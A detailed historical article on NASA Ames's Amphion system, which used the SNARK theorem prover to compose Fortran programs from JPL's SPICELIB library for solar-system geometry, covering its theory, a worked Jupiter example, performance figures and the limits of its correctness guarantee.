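# Amphion: NASA Ames's system for synthesizing space software by theorem proving

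## The problem and the method before Amphion: the SPICE library and programs from proofs, 1969 to 1993

Amphion was a computer system that wrote programs for planetary scientists. A user drew a diagram of a question about the geometry of the solar system, such as the angle at which sunlight strikes a point on Jupiter, and Amphion produced a Fortran program that computed the answer. Michael Lowry, Andrew Philpot, Thomas Pressburger and Ian Underwood built it in the early 1990s at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, with Mark Stickel and Richard Waldinger of the research institute SRI International. They installed it at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in December 1993. Amphion used an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in formal logic. The prover established that the user's question had an answer, and Amphion extracted from the proof a Fortran program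 built from subroutines in SPICELIB, a JPL library. The system was named after a son of Zeus in Greek myth who played the lyre so well that stones moved into place to form the walls of Thebes, much as the system assembled subroutines into programs.

### The SPICE library and its users

To interpret an image from a spacecraft, a scientist needs to know where the spacecraft was, which way the camera pointed, how the target was oriented and what part of its surface was in view. *Overview of SPICE*, a set of slides from JPL's Navigation and Ancillary Information Facility (NAIF), calls this observation geometry. NAIF maintains SPICE, a system for computing it. The name stands for spacecraft, planet, instrument, C-matrix (a matrix that records an instrument's orientation) and events.

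SPICE consists of data and software. The data files, called kernels, hold the positions and velocities of planets and spacecraft over time (ephemerides) and the pointing of instruments. According to NASA PDS's *A Very Brief Introduction to SPICE*, they also record how each instrument is mounted on its spacecraft and the size and shape of the bodies it observes. SPICELIB is the Fortran version of the software. Wright, who worked at NAIF, writes in *Porting the SPICE Library* (1999) that NAIF created SPICE in the early 1990s, and counts 952 Fortran routines with 79,369 lines of executable code and nearly twice as many lines of comment. Some routines read the kernels, while others do geometry and matrix arithmetic or convert between time formats. The scientist writes a program that calls them in the right order. *AMPHION*, a 1994 paper on automatic programming by Lowry, Philpot and colleagues,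 lists eclipses, occultations (one body passing in front of another), moon shadows and illumination angles as typical problems. SPICE is still in use. According to *SPICE*, NAIF's home page for the system, it is free to space agencies, scientists and engineers around the world, and some heliophysics and Earth science missions now use it as well as planetary ones.

A user has to get many details right to make even a single call. Wright prints a sample program, in the later C version of the library, that finds the position and velocity of one body relative to another. The program first loads a file of leap seconds and a file of ephemerides, then converts the date into seconds counted from the year 2000. It then calls the routine that computes the position and velocity, with five inputs: the target, the time, the reference frame (an origin and three perpendicular axes), the observer, and a flag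 for the type of correction. Corrections are available because light takes time to travel, so an observer sees Jupiter where it was when the light left it. One setting of the flag returns the geometric position, without correction. Another corrects for the light's travel time, and a third also corrects for the small apparent shift caused by the observer's motion.

All three settings return plausible numbers. The Fortran compiler doesn't help much either, because a position, a direction and the three radii of a planet can all be plain arrays of three real numbers. A program that passes a position in the wrong frame will compile, run and print a wrong answer.

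NAIF documented all this carefully, and the Amphion team thought the library extremely well engineered, but few users studied the documentation. Those who wrote their own programs seldom called more than a few core routines, mostly the ones for planetary positions, and many had written analytic geometry code that duplicated what was already in SPICELIB. Many others asked NAIF's staff to write the program for them, which slowed the staff's work on the library. In a shorter 1994 overview, also titled *AMPHION*, Lowry, Philpot and colleagues called the obstacle a "knowledge barrier" because learning the library often looked like more work than writing the code from scratch. They offered this as an observation about users and gave no counts.

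The users were planetary scientists who knew the geometry and could readily say which angle they wanted, between which two lines and at which point on the surface. They didn't know the many conventions for frames, units and time formats. If a machine could supply those conventions, the scientists would only have to state the question.

### How a proof can contain a program

A specification states formally what a program must compute, without saying how. In *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978), Zohar Manna of Stanford and Richard Waldinger, who later worked on Amphion, specify the integer square root of a nonnegative integer n as an integer z such that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². Anyone can check a proposed z against this condition, but it does not suggest a method for finding one.

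Deductive synthesis gets from the specification to a method by way of a theorem:

> For every input x there exists an output y such that P(x, y).

Here P is the relation the specification requires between input and output. The general form also has a condition on x that excludes illegal inputs, such as a negative n. A theorem prover searches for a proof, and the program is extracted from it.

This works only if the proof is constructive, meaning that it exhibits the y whose existence it establishes, and many valid proofs are not. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) gives a small example. A machine at place *a* has to reach *d*. Action *i* takes it to *b* or *c*, and nobody can tell beforehand which. Action *j* leads from *b* to *d*, and action *k* leads from *c* to *d*. Some sequence of actions therefore reaches *d*, because either *i* then *j* or *i* then *k*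 must succeed, but the proof does not establish which one, so it is useless as a set of instructions. Green added a test and a conditional to the logic so that the prover could return a single answer: do *i*, then do *j* if the machine is at *b*, and otherwise *k*.

The term that a proof supplies for y is called the witness. Because the theorem covers every x, the witness must be an expression in x that gives a correct output for any x. If that expression uses only operations a computer can carry out, it is a program.

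### A toy proof

Suppose a library contains a routine, `euclidist`, that computes the distance between two points in Cartesian coordinates. UT Austin's *Deductive Composition of Programs* describes such a routine with one axiom:

- **Distance:** if cartesian(p) and cartesian(q), then distance(p, q, euclidist(p, q)).

In words, when p and q are both in Cartesian coordinates, the distance between them is whatever `euclidist` returns. To make the problem slightly harder, let the first input, a, be in Cartesian coordinates and the second, b, in polar coordinates (a distance from the origin and an angle). Give the library a conversion routine, `to_cart`, and two more axioms:

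- **Conversion:** if polar(q), then cartesian(to_cart(q)).
- **Same point:** if polar(q) and distance(p, to_cart(q), d), then distance(p, q, d).

The last axiom holds because conversion changes a point's description but not its location. The theorem to prove is that there exists some z such that distance(a, b, z) holds.

The prover works by refutation. It assumes that no such z exists and tries to derive a contradiction. Its main tool is resolution, a rule that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Resolution takes two statements, one of which asserts something that the other denies, removes the clashing parts, and combines what is left of both. The clashing parts must first be made to match by unification, which finds values for the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, distance(a, b, z) and distance(p, q, euclidist(p, q)) become identical when p is replaced by a, q by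 b, and z by euclidist(a, b). The letters a and b stay fixed because they stand for the inputs.

Green turned this into a way of computing by adding an extra term, the "answer literal", to the denied theorem. The term plays no part in the reasoning, but whenever unification replaces z with a value, it also puts that value into the answer.

| Step | What the prover still has to contradict | Answer so far |
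|---|---|---|
| Deny the theorem | not distance(a, b, z) | z |
| Resolve with Same point | not polar(b), or not distance(a, to_cart(b), z) | z |
| Resolve with Distance | not polar(b), or not cartesian(a), or not cartesian(to_cart(b)) | euclidist(a, to_cart(b)) |
| Resolve with Conversion | not polar(b), or not cartesian(a) | euclidist(a, to_cart(b)) |
| Resolve with the known facts polar(b) and cartesian(a) | nothing: contradiction | euclidist(a, to_cart(b)) |

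The final answer is a two-line program that converts b to Cartesian coordinates and then calls `euclidist`. The prover added the conversion on its own because `euclidist` has a precondition that b does not meet.

The table omits the wrong steps the prover could have taken. At the start, it could have applied the Distance axiom directly to b. That leaves "not cartesian(b)", which no axiom contradicts, so the attempt fails. Or it could have applied Same point again, to to_cart(b), looked for the distance to to_cart(to_cart(b)), and continued this way forever. A person would quickly see that this is pointless, but a prover without guidance keeps all these lines open, and each leads to others. If every step offers ten choices, a proof of twenty steps is one among 10²⁰ sequences. The search is manageable with three axioms, but a realistic library needs a few hundred.

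### From Green to Manna and Waldinger

Green developed the method at the Stanford Research Institute (later SRI), originally as a way to answer questions. Green's thesis of the same year, *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, extended resolution so that a system could respond to a question about whether something exists by returning the thing itself instead of just "yes". The program was called QA3, and it could treat writing software as another kind of question.

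A single relation can express four different tasks as theorems to prove. Let R(x, y) mean that list y is a sorted version of list x. A theorem prover can check a result by proving R(a, b) for two given lists, and it can sort the list a by proving that some y satisfies R(a, y). It can verify an existing sorting program g by proving R(x, g(x)) for every x, and it can write a sorting program by proving that for every x some y satisfies R(x, y).

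QA3 achieved modest results with this. It wrote a program that puts a pair of numbers in order, returning the pair unchanged if the first is smaller and reversed if not. Sorting a list of any length was harder. Such a program calls itself on shorter and shorter lists, so a proof about it needs mathematical induction, and Green had to formulate the induction axiom by hand for each function. For sorting, Green put the induction hypothesis into the question and supplied a ready-made routine for merging one element into a sorted list. QA3 still failed to find the program in a reasonable time, although Green had found a correct proof within the same formalism. It succeeded later with a different set of axioms for the same problem. The outcome therefore depended on how a person had phrased the facts as well as on whether they were sufficient.

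At the same 1969 conference, Waldinger and Lee's *PROW* (1969) presented a program that turned a specification in predicate calculus into a LISP program. Its axioms described only the subject of the problem, and a separate stage translated the result of the proof into LISP, so a user could change the target language by modifying that stage. Green thought this separation very promising. QA3 mixed facts about the problem with facts about LISP, and its prover wasted effort combining them. Amphion would also leave the choice of programming language to a translator that ran after the proof.

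Enthusiasm for synthesizing programs by theorem proving cooled. An early SRI proposal, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called the performance of the theorem-proving program writers "unimpressive" beside that of a human being, and partly blamed weak provers. Manna and Waldinger recount that theorem proving and program synthesis separated during the 1970s. New theorem provers supported induction but no longer supported theorems of the form "there exists", which are needed to obtain a witness and therefore a program. Program synthesis researchers turned to rewriting specifications step by step into code, without unification or induction.

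Manna and Waldinger proposed recombining these techniques in a single framework. Their proofs are tables with three columns, for assertions (what the prover may assume), goals (what it has to show) and output. The output column serves the same purpose as Green's answer literal, recording beside each line the program fragment built so far. The proof is finished when a goal reduces to "true" and the output next to it contains only operations of the target language. The framework also includes induction, which makes recursive programs possible, and rewriting rules that work in only one direction. For instance, a rule may replace x + 0 with x but never x with x + 0, which removes one source of endless useless steps.

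The 1978 report described the logic but deliberately left out how to direct the search, and no implementation existed. Manna and Waldinger published an article of the same title in a leading journal in 1980. Their tutorial *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1992) restated the approach's central requirement, that the proof be "sufficiently constructive" to indicate a way of computing the output. The Amphion team recommended this tutorial as an introduction to the method. After more than twenty years the theory was well developed, but the combinatorial explosion still limited fully automatic synthesis to small examples, and anything larger needed an expert to guide the proof.

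### Composing routines instead of inventing them

Much of the difficulty comes from loops and recursion. To write a sorting program from primitive operations, a system has to discover an induction, and it could try infinitely many hypotheses. In SPICELIB, the subroutines already contain the loops. A program that finds an illumination angle is a sequence of library calls in which each result feeds later ones, like a larger version of euclidist(a, to_cart(b)), so its proof needs no induction. The prover has to break the problem into parts that match available routines, then connect them with conversions of frame, unit and time.

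The axioms can be shallower too. Green had warned, when discussing a robot that had to work out how to use a ramp, that with very general axioms the prover may have to rederive much of mathematics or physics to reach a simple answer. The Distance axiom above avoids this risk because it doesn't mention squares or square roots. It states only what the routine returns and under what condition, which is all that a proof about calling the routine requires.

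Others had already used logic to compose software from libraries. Lowry and colleagues name Enn Tyugu's work as the closest to their own, but note that he used propositional logic where Amphion used full predicate logic. The difference matters for SPICELIB because a routine may be correct only when its arguments share the same coordinate frame, whichever frame that is. Propositional logic can express that one quantity is computable from two others, but it has no direct way to express this condition because it has no variables ranging over objects. Predicate logic needs only a single variable for the frame. Its extra expressive power also brings back the search problem, and conversions between frames can produce the same kind of endless chain that `to_cart` did in the toy example.

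Working at the level of the library also limits what the proof can guarantee. *The deductive composition of astronomical software from subroutine libraries* (Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues, 1994) states that an Amphion program is certain to meet its specification and needs no further verification, provided that the specification, the axioms and the system itself are correct. Amphion did not try to verify the Fortran routines, so the axioms describing them are correct only if the routines work as described. If `euclidist` contained a bug, the Distance axiom would be false, but the proof would still succeed and the program would return a wrong distance.

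## How Amphion turned a diagram into a Fortran program, 1993 to 1994

In 1994 the Galileo spacecraft was on its way to Jupiter. How bright a patch of the planet looks in an image depends partly on how steeply sunlight strikes it, so scientists need the solar incidence angle, which is the angle between the direction of the Sun and a line pointing straight out from the surface (the surface normal). Lowry and colleagues show how Amphion handled a request for a program to compute this angle at the point where an instrument's boresight, the center line of its view, meets the planet. The program takes an instrument's identification number and a reading of Galileo's internal clock, and returns the angle in radians. Amphion generated the program in 96 seconds of processor time on a Sun Sparc 2 workstation.

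The user drew a diagram in Amphion's graphical editor, and a checker tested whether the question had a definite answer. The theorem prover SNARK, which Stickel developed at SRI, then proved that the angle exists and returned a witness, which a translator turned into Fortran. Everything about the solar system came from the domain theory, a set of axioms describing the subject, the subroutine library and the relation between them; the editor, checker and prover contained nothing specific to astronomy. To apply Amphion to another library, the team had to write a new domain theory and adjust the prover's search to suit it.

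### Drawing the question

A user first laid out objects and the relationships between them, then marked some of the objects as inputs or outputs. The diagram for this problem has icons for Jupiter, the Sun and Galileo, each tied to a time. Other icons stand for the boresight ray, the point where it meets Jupiter, the surface normal there, and a ray from that point to the Sun. Most of the arrows run from an object to whatever it helps define, with a label such as "at-time" or "normal-to". Two photons, one going from the Sun to Jupiter and the other from Jupiter to Galileo, express the requirement that light had time to make each trip.

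Users added objects through menus. Each choice opened a template whose slots were also menus, listing only the options that fitted the diagram so far. Amphion compiled these menus from the domain theory, so changing the axioms also changed the editor and kept the two consistent. The editor rejected circular definitions, but users did not have to match types exactly. If a user asked for the distance to Jupiter, Amphion used the planet's center as the endpoint. Users dealt with frames, units and time systems only when they marked an input or output, which opened a menu of possible formats.

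Amphion translated the diagram into logic. In simplified notation, the specification looks like this:

```
lambda (Instrument-Id, Clock-Reading)
find   (Angle)
exists (Boresight, Hit, Normal, To-Sun,
        T-Galileo, T-Jupiter, T-Sun, ...)
    Hit    = intersect(Boresight, Jupiter at T-Jupiter)
  & Normal = the normal to Jupiter at Hit
  & To-Sun = the ray from Hit to the Sun at T-Sun
  & lightlike(Jupiter, T-Jupiter, Galileo, T-Galileo)
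  & lightlike(Sun, T-Sun, Jupiter, T-Jupiter)
  & ...
```

"Lambda" introduces the inputs, and "find" introduces the outputs, which the proof must provide a way to compute. "Exists" introduces intermediate objects that the user needs to mention but doesn't want returned. The full specification has thirteen conditions, most of which are equations that define one object in terms of others. The photons became the `lightlike` constraints above, which relate two times without giving a formula for either.

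Before generating any code, Amphion tried to solve an abstracted version of the problem that left out the conditions on input and output formats. If the user had forgotten the photon from the Sun to Jupiter, for example, Amphion would report T-Sun as under-constrained because it could not express that variable in terms of the inputs. If the user separately fixed the time at Jupiter, that variable would be over-constrained, because the photon from Jupiter to Galileo already determines it.

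### The three parts of the domain theory

The abstract theory defines the terms used in the diagrams, which include points, rays and ellipsoids from Euclidean geometry as well as planets, spacecraft and photons. Some of its axioms are definitions, such as the one that defines a planet's equatorial plane as the plane through its center perpendicular to its north pole. The team and a domain expert chose the terms by starting with nine typical problems and revising the vocabulary over a couple of weeks until they could state all nine naturally.

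The concrete theory describes the types of data that SPICELIB routines work on, such as vectors of three real numbers. Like Fortran, it does not by itself distinguish a vector that represents a position from one that represents a direction or a set of radii.

The implementation relation connects the two theories by means of abstraction maps. An abstraction map is a function from a concrete representation to the abstract object it stands for. The example needs three of them, abbreviated here as follows:

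- `point(F, c)` is the point whose coordinates in frame F are c.
- `direction(F, c)` is the direction with components c in frame F.
- `ellipsoid(F, r)` is the ellipsoid with radii r along the axes of F.

The same three numbers can therefore stand for different objects, depending on the map and the frame. Amphion's notation makes each map a term in the logic, so the prover can leave the frame as an unknown and find its value by unification, as it finds any other value.

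### Finding the times

SNARK first solved the problem in abstract terms, and that included working out when the light left each body. The user had specified only the time at Galileo. Two axioms describe `lightlike`, which holds when a photon leaving the center of one body at one time reaches the center of another at a later time:

```
lightlike(S, sent(S, R, t), R, t)
lightlike(S, t, R, received(S, R, t))
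```

Here `sent(S, R, t)` is the time at which light must leave S to reach R at time t, and `received` is its inverse. The specification requires `lightlike(Jupiter, T-Jupiter, Galileo, T-Galileo)`. Unifying this with the `sent` axiom gives a value for T-Jupiter, and the photon from the Sun then gives one for T-Sun:

```
T-Jupiter := sent(Jupiter, Galileo, T-Galileo)
T-Sun     := sent(Sun, Jupiter, T-Jupiter)
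```

The prover could also have reached a dead end by applying the `received` axiom to the photon from the Sun. This defines T-Jupiter in terms of T-Sun, which is still unknown, and neither axiom can then connect it to the time at Galileo.

In the Fortran program, these two substitutions became two subtractions. The variable E holds the time at Galileo, converted from the spacecraft's clock. A call to the routine SPKEZ returns LTJUGA, the light time between Jupiter and Galileo, and the program computes the time at Jupiter as `X = E - LTJUGA`. A second call, for time X, returns LTSUJU, the light time between the Sun and Jupiter, and the program computes the time at the Sun as `X1 = X - LTSUJU`.

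The program corrects for light time even though both calls set the correction flag to "NONE". It discards the positions that SPKEZ returns and keeps only the light times. It then looks up Jupiter's position at X and the Sun's at X1.

Sunlight takes about 43 minutes to reach Jupiter. The Sun moves only a few tens of kilometers in that time, measured from the solar system's center of mass, so correcting its position for the delay barely changes this angle. But Jupiter turns about 26 degrees in 43 minutes, so a program that used the planet's orientation at X1 instead of X would put the camera's target on the wrong part of the globe.

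### Matching the frames

The next task was to find the point where the boresight meets Jupiter. The SPICELIB routine SURFPT computes this from the coordinates of an observer, the components of a viewing direction and three radii. Its axiom, in the abbreviated notation, is:

```
intersect(ray(point(F, o), direction(F, d)), ellipsoid(F, r))
    = point(F, surfpt(o, d, r))
```

The equation describes two ways to find the same point. On the left, the numbers o, d and r represent a ray and an ellipsoid, which are then intersected in abstract geometry. On the right, SURFPT computes the coordinates of the intersection directly from the numbers. Mathematicians call this a commutative diagram, and all of Amphion's implementation axioms have the same structure.

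The frame F occurs four times in the axiom, and unification must give it the same value each time. The axiom thus expresses SURFPT's main precondition, that the observer, direction, ellipsoid and answer must all use the same frame.

The Galileo problem did not satisfy this condition at first. SPICE gives the spacecraft's position in J2000, a standard frame whose axes keep a fixed orientation relative to the stars. Jupiter's radii describe its shape only in a frame aligned with the planet's own axes. With g for Galileo's coordinates, b for the components of the boresight and r for the radii, SNARK had this expression:

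```
intersect(ray(point(J2000, g), direction(J2000, b)),
          ellipsoid(Jupiter-Frame, r))
```

It cannot match the SURFPT axiom, because F would have to be J2000 in two places and Jupiter-Frame in a third. Another axiom supplied a way out:

```
point(f, v) = point(k, convert(f, k, v))
```

It says that converting coordinates from frame f to frame k leaves the point itself unchanged. A similar axiom covers directions, with a conversion abbreviated here as `turn`. SNARK applied both by paramodulation, an inference rule that replaces equals by equals after matching terms by unification. The axioms do not say which frame to convert to, so the result contained two new unknowns, F1 and F2:

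```
intersect(ray(point(F1, convert(J2000, F1, g)),
              direction(F2, turn(J2000, F2, b))),
          ellipsoid(Jupiter-Frame, r))
```

This expression does match. The ellipsoid forces F to be Jupiter-Frame, and since F must have the same value everywhere, the two unknowns follow:

```
F  := Jupiter-Frame
F1 := Jupiter-Frame
F2 := Jupiter-Frame
```

A further paramodulation replaced the abstract intersection with a call to the routine:

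```
point(Jupiter-Frame,
      surfpt(convert(J2000, Jupiter-Frame, g),
             turn(J2000, Jupiter-Frame, b),
             r))
```

As in the toy proof, the prover added the two conversions on its own, but they became different Fortran code. To convert Galileo's position, the program subtracts Jupiter's position and then multiplies by a rotation matrix, because the frames have different origins and axes. The program only rotates the boresight, because a direction doesn't depend on the origin.

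Human programmers do much the same. *Ellipses Required Reading*, NAIF's guide to the SPICELIB routines for ellipses and ellipsoids, includes a sample program for finding the point on a body directly below an observer. The program rotates the observer's position into the body's frame before calling the geometry routine. When the user asks for light-time correction, it computes the rotation for the observing time minus the light time.

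### Directing the search

The conversion axioms can apply almost anywhere, so they can set off the same endless chains as `to_cart` did in the toy example. *Transformation Systems at NASA Ames* divides Amphion's axioms into three kinds. Some solve a constraint, as the `sent` axiom does, some implement an abstract operation with a routine, as the SURFPT axiom does, and the conversion axioms connect the routines. The team wanted SNARK to solve the constraints first and then replace abstract operations with routines, using conversions only where the routines needed them to fit together. Three settings pushed the search in that direction.

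The set-of-support strategy restricted the prover, SNARK, to inferences that involve the denied theorem or something derived from it, so it never drew inferences from the axioms alone.

A recursive path ordering ranked symbols for abstract operations, such as `intersect`, above those for routines, such as `surfpt`, and determined which equations SNARK could use as one-way rewrite rules. This rewriting, called demodulation, replaces a term with a simpler equivalent and discards the original, so it adds no branches to the search. The conversion axiom has the same map on both sides, with different frames, and the prover may need it in either direction. SNARK therefore had to apply it by paramodulation, which adds a branch to the search because it keeps the old expression alongside the new one.

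The last setting was a function that ordered SNARK's agenda, the list of statements still to process. It counted the abstract symbols in each statement and moved statements with many of them down the list. Relations such as `lightlike`, which no routine implements directly, carried the heaviest penalty, so the prover favored lines of reasoning that had already eliminated them. Buntine and colleagues write that this function was difficult to devise because its author had to reason about the prover's behavior as well as the axioms.

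Combining path orderings with set of support made Amphion's proof method incomplete, meaning that it could fail to find a proof even when one existed. For example, suppose the axioms are c = a and c = b, the ordering allows only the replacement of c by a or b, and the theorem to prove is a = b. The theorem contains no c, so neither equation applies to it. Combining the two axioms would give a = b immediately, but set of support forbids that step. Either restriction alone would still allow the proof.

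Amphion could therefore fail to produce a program for a solvable problem, though Buntine and colleagues report that this caused no trouble in practice. This failure was also safe, because Amphion returned nothing when its search missed a proof. An unsound inference could have produced a wrong program.

### From the witness to Fortran

SNARK's witness was a single nested expression, something like `vsep(..., surfnm(..., surfpt(...)))`. The team allowed the expression to contain only symbols for library routines and basic operations, so no abstract operation like `intersect` could remain. The translator then turned the expression into a sequence of Fortran statements.

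The translator began by naming parts of the expression, so that one call could pass its result to the next. If the same part occurred several times, the generated program computed it once. In the Jupiter program, a single call produces the rotation matrix MJUPIT, and four later calls use it. The translator also handled routines that return several values. In the logic, `surfpt` returns a point, but the Fortran routine has another output, so the translator added a dummy variable to receive it. Only the last stage, which wrote out the declarations and calls, depended on Fortran. Lowry and colleagues estimated that adapting the translator to another language, such as C, would take two weeks.

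The resulting program has 23 subroutine calls, two subtractions and a final function call, with no loops or branches. The table groups the calls by purpose, so their order differs slightly from the order in which they run.

| Routines | Purpose |
|---|---|
| SCS2E, SCE2T | Convert the clock reading to the time formats that the other routines need |
| SPKEZ (twice) | Find the light times that give X and X1 |
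| SPKSSB (three times) | Look up the positions of Galileo at E, Jupiter at X and the Sun at X1 |
| CKGPAV | Look up the camera's orientation |
| BODVAR, BODMAT | Get Jupiter's radii and the rotation into its frame at time X |
| VSUB, MXV (twice) | Convert Galileo's position and the boresight into Jupiter's frame |
| SURFPT, SURFNM | Find the point on Jupiter and the surface normal there |
| VSUB (twice), MTXV, MXV | Find the direction from that point to the Sun |
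| VSEP | Compute the angle |

The remaining four calls, to VEQU, only copy vectors.

### What the proof guarantees

Lowry and colleagues describe a synthesized program as correct "with respect to the domain theory" and argue that people therefore need to verify only that theory, and only once. This saves work when one theory serves many programs, but it means that each program's correctness depends heavily on the theory and on everything surrounding the proof.

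Amphion starts from the user's specification, so if the user attaches the surface normal to the wrong point, it will produce a program that correctly answers a different question. A scientist can inspect a diagram more easily than Fortran, but no one can prove that the diagram expresses what the scientist meant.

The SURFPT axiom above leaves out a case. It equates the intersection with the routine's result for every ray, but a camera can easily point past the edge of Jupiter. *Ellipses Required Reading* explains that when the ray misses, SURFPT sets an output called FOUND to false and returns the zero vector. The Jupiter program stores FOUND in the dummy variable DMY170 and never checks it, so if the boresight misses the planet, the program continues with a point that isn't on the surface.

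Outside researchers found the same weakness. Rugaber, Stirewalt and Wills (1996), in *Understanding Interleaved Code*, analyzed SPICELIB at Georgia Tech in collaboration with the Ames group. They found that Amphion's domain theory did not express the preconditions that routines check for themselves, such as SURFPT's requirement for a nonzero direction vector. Their final report to NASA, *The Detection and Extraction of Interleaved Code Segments*, lists outputs that the domain theory ignored. Four belong to CKGPAV, which looks up the camera's orientation. One of the four is its own FOUND flag, which shows whether the files contain pointing data for the requested time. The Jupiter program discards that flag too.

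The guarantee also depends on the subroutines and the data they read. A bug in SNARK could let an invalid inference through. The translator worked after the proof was finished, so its correctness depended on its own rules. Buntine and colleagues describe those rules as correctness-preserving but add that their type checker could not analyze the complicated ones.

The Jupiter program as printed contains two errors. After SURFPT has found the point P in Jupiter's frame, the program needs P in J2000 to compare it with the Sun's position. It should rotate P to the J2000 axes and then add Jupiter's position. Instead, it subtracts Jupiter's position from P while the two are still in different frames, and then rotates the difference. Suppose that the two frames have parallel axes, the Sun is at the origin, Jupiter is at (5, 0, 0), and the camera points at the spot on Jupiter nearest the Sun. The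 Sun is directly overhead there, so the angle should be 0 degrees, but the printed program gives 180. A misprint is unlikely, because the program for a related problem in the team's shorter overview makes the same pair of calls.

The other error is in how the program gets the boresight. It copies three consecutive numbers from the camera's orientation matrix, starting at row 3, column 1. Fortran stores a matrix column by column, so these are the last number of the first column and the first two of the second, which do not form a row or a column. Lowry and colleagues do not discuss either error. The faults could lie in the axioms or in the translator. The proof takes the axioms as given and ends before translation, so it would not reveal a fault in either.

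## Test results, use and the cost of tuning, 1993 to 2005

Amphion took 96 seconds to generate the Jupiter program, which was longer than usual. The Ames team began trials with planetary scientists in August 1993, and in November it recorded the time and the number of inference steps for 38 specifications. Amphion generated most of these programs in under a minute of processor time, and none took more than three minutes. Each run included about 20 seconds for loading the domain theory into SNARK.

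By 1994 Amphion had produced more than a hundred programs. Lowry and colleagues wrote that it routinely generated programs in under three minutes. In their shorter overview, they reported that four programs had taken longer, and the team also stated that none had taken more than five minutes. These statements are compatible if the four slow programs came from outside the November test and took between three and five minutes. Without the special search settings, some of the same proofs had taken hours or even days.

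### How the search grew

Combinatorial explosion had confined earlier systems to small examples, so the team also wanted to know how quickly the work increased as proofs got longer. It compared the number of search steps (all the resolutions and paramodulations SNARK performed while looking for a proof) with the proof length (the number of those steps the finished proof needed). For example, if SNARK performed 400 steps to find a 40-step proof, a tenth of its work was useful.

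In an exponential search, the useful fraction falls sharply as proofs get longer. If each step of a proof offers two choices and the prover tries every combination, a 10-step proof takes about a thousand search steps and a 20-step proof takes about a million, so the useful fraction falls from 1 percent to 0.002 percent. But the team found no correlation between the useful fraction and proof length in the November data.

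Processor time showed weak exponential growth with proof length. The team attributed this to the larger expressions in longer proofs, which slow down matching and simplification at each step. The team also traced much of the remaining search to paramodulation with the conversion axioms.

These results were encouraging, but they came from a prover that the team had already tuned to this domain theory, working on programs of one to three dozen subroutine calls. They don't show how the search would grow for much larger programs.

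### How much time users saved

The team estimated that Amphion made its users about ten times as productive. Scientists could write their own specifications after a one-hour tutorial. According to Lowry and colleagues, an experienced user needed five minutes to specify a program that SPICELIB's developers would take an hour to code. A new user needed fifteen minutes to specify a program that someone new to SPICELIB would take "a couple of days" to get working. Elsewhere, the team put the SPICELIB newcomer's time at most of a day.

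These figures came from watching users over about six months, and Lowry and colleagues called the tenfold gain a qualitative assessment. They reported no controlled comparison of similar people solving the same problems with and without Amphion, and they didn't say how many scientists took part.

The comparison also includes debugging time for hand coding but not for Amphion, where timing ends when the specification is complete. That would be fair if the generated programs were always right, but the published Jupiter program has errors that make its answer wrong. A scientist who relied on the guarantee would have had little reason to test the program.

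Users saved more time by modifying existing diagrams instead of starting from a blank screen. The team made the Jupiter diagram this way in a few minutes. A small change in a diagram can alter the code in many places. For example, a related program computes the solar incidence angle at the point on Jupiter closest to Galileo, wherever the camera is pointing. It has 19 subroutine calls instead of 23, because it doesn't look up the camera's orientation or rotate the boresight, and it calls NEARPT instead of SURFPT. Amphion generated it in 52 seconds.

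### Use at JPL and elsewhere

After Amphion was installed at JPL in December 1993, NAIF's technical leader, who had no background in formal methods, demonstrated it to other groups there. The Ames team planned to start trials at other sites in late summer 1994 and then distribute it to SPICE users generally. The team also planned to use Amphion in a scheduling system for Cassini, the Saturn mission NASA launched in 1997.

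By 1995 Amphion had generated geometry calculations and animations for the Cassini mission's science planning, and space scientists were using its programs frequently. In *Automated Software Engineering Research at NASA Ames*, a summary of a 1998 talk, Lowry, Van Baalen and Havelund give an example of a question it could handle: when can Cassini, in orbit around Saturn, send an unobstructed signal to the Goldstone station on Earth? By 1998 Amphion could also animate the results of a generated program and explain its code.

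Roach and Van Baalen wrote in *Experience Report on Automated Procedure Construction for Deductive Synthesis* (2002) that space scientists were still using programs generated by Amphion. Those Fortran programs ran without Amphion, so this doesn't show that anyone was still using the system itself. The team appears not to have published how many people used Amphion or when they stopped, and it is unclear whether the planned distribution took place. The November 2016 version of NAIF's *SPICE aware Tools List* includes dozens of programs but not Amphion, though this is weak evidence because the list offers only examples. One of its entries is WebGeocalc, a graphical interface to many SPICE computations that NAIF was then developing with NASA Ames.

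The team also applied Amphion to computational fluid dynamics (Amphion/CFD) and Space Shuttle navigation (Amphion/TOT). Amphion/CFD used subroutines that lay out a grid around an airplane, and Buntine and colleagues describe it as a smaller experiment. The solar system version, Amphion/NAIF, remained the most mature, and the team used it for its performance tests.

### Keeping the axioms correct

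The domain theory changed often, which weakened the team's argument that people could save a great deal of work by verifying only the theory, and only once. A NAIF expert and specialists in automated reasoning spent three months building the first version. The theory grew from just over 200 axioms in 1994 to more than 300 by 1995. By then it had gone through over a dozen major extensions and revisions, each of which changed what people had to check.

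Scientists and engineers at NASA could help check the axioms. They disliked the notation but understood logic well enough to suggest corrections. The team also wrote a type checker. It can catch an axiom that applies an operation to the wrong kind of object, but not one that states a false relationship between objects of the right kinds. Buntine and colleagues also tried completion, a procedure that derives new equations from existing ones until the order of rewriting no longer affects the result, and that can expose contradictions along the way. They did not pursue it far because they "got lost" deciding in which direction to use the equations it produced.

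A new axiom also had to keep the search manageable, which was harder to judge than whether it was true. An expert can decide whether an axiom about SURFPT is true without looking at the other axioms. Adding a true axiom cannot invalidate an existing proof, but it can make the proof much harder to find because it gives the prover more steps to try. New definitions and descriptions of routines were usually harmless. Axioms that interacted with existing ones often made the search explode, and Roach and Van Baalen write that these interactions were hard to predict. In their experience, every change to the theory meant tuning the system again.

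Tuning Amphion took time and rare skills. Van Baalen and Roach recall in *Using Decision Procedures to Build Domain-Specific Deductive Synthesis Systems* that the developers first considered Prolog, a logic programming language, but found it unsuitable because the domain theory relied so heavily on equations. The developers then moved to a general theorem prover, which took a very long time to make efficient.

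Tuning could also make the axioms harder to check, because one way to speed up a prover is to rewrite the axioms to suit it. Amphion let users treat a planet as a point, for example, and the team could have expressed this with the upper of these two axioms:

```
isbody?(b) => coerce-to-point(b) = center-of(b)

coerce-to-point(body(b)) = center-of(b)
```

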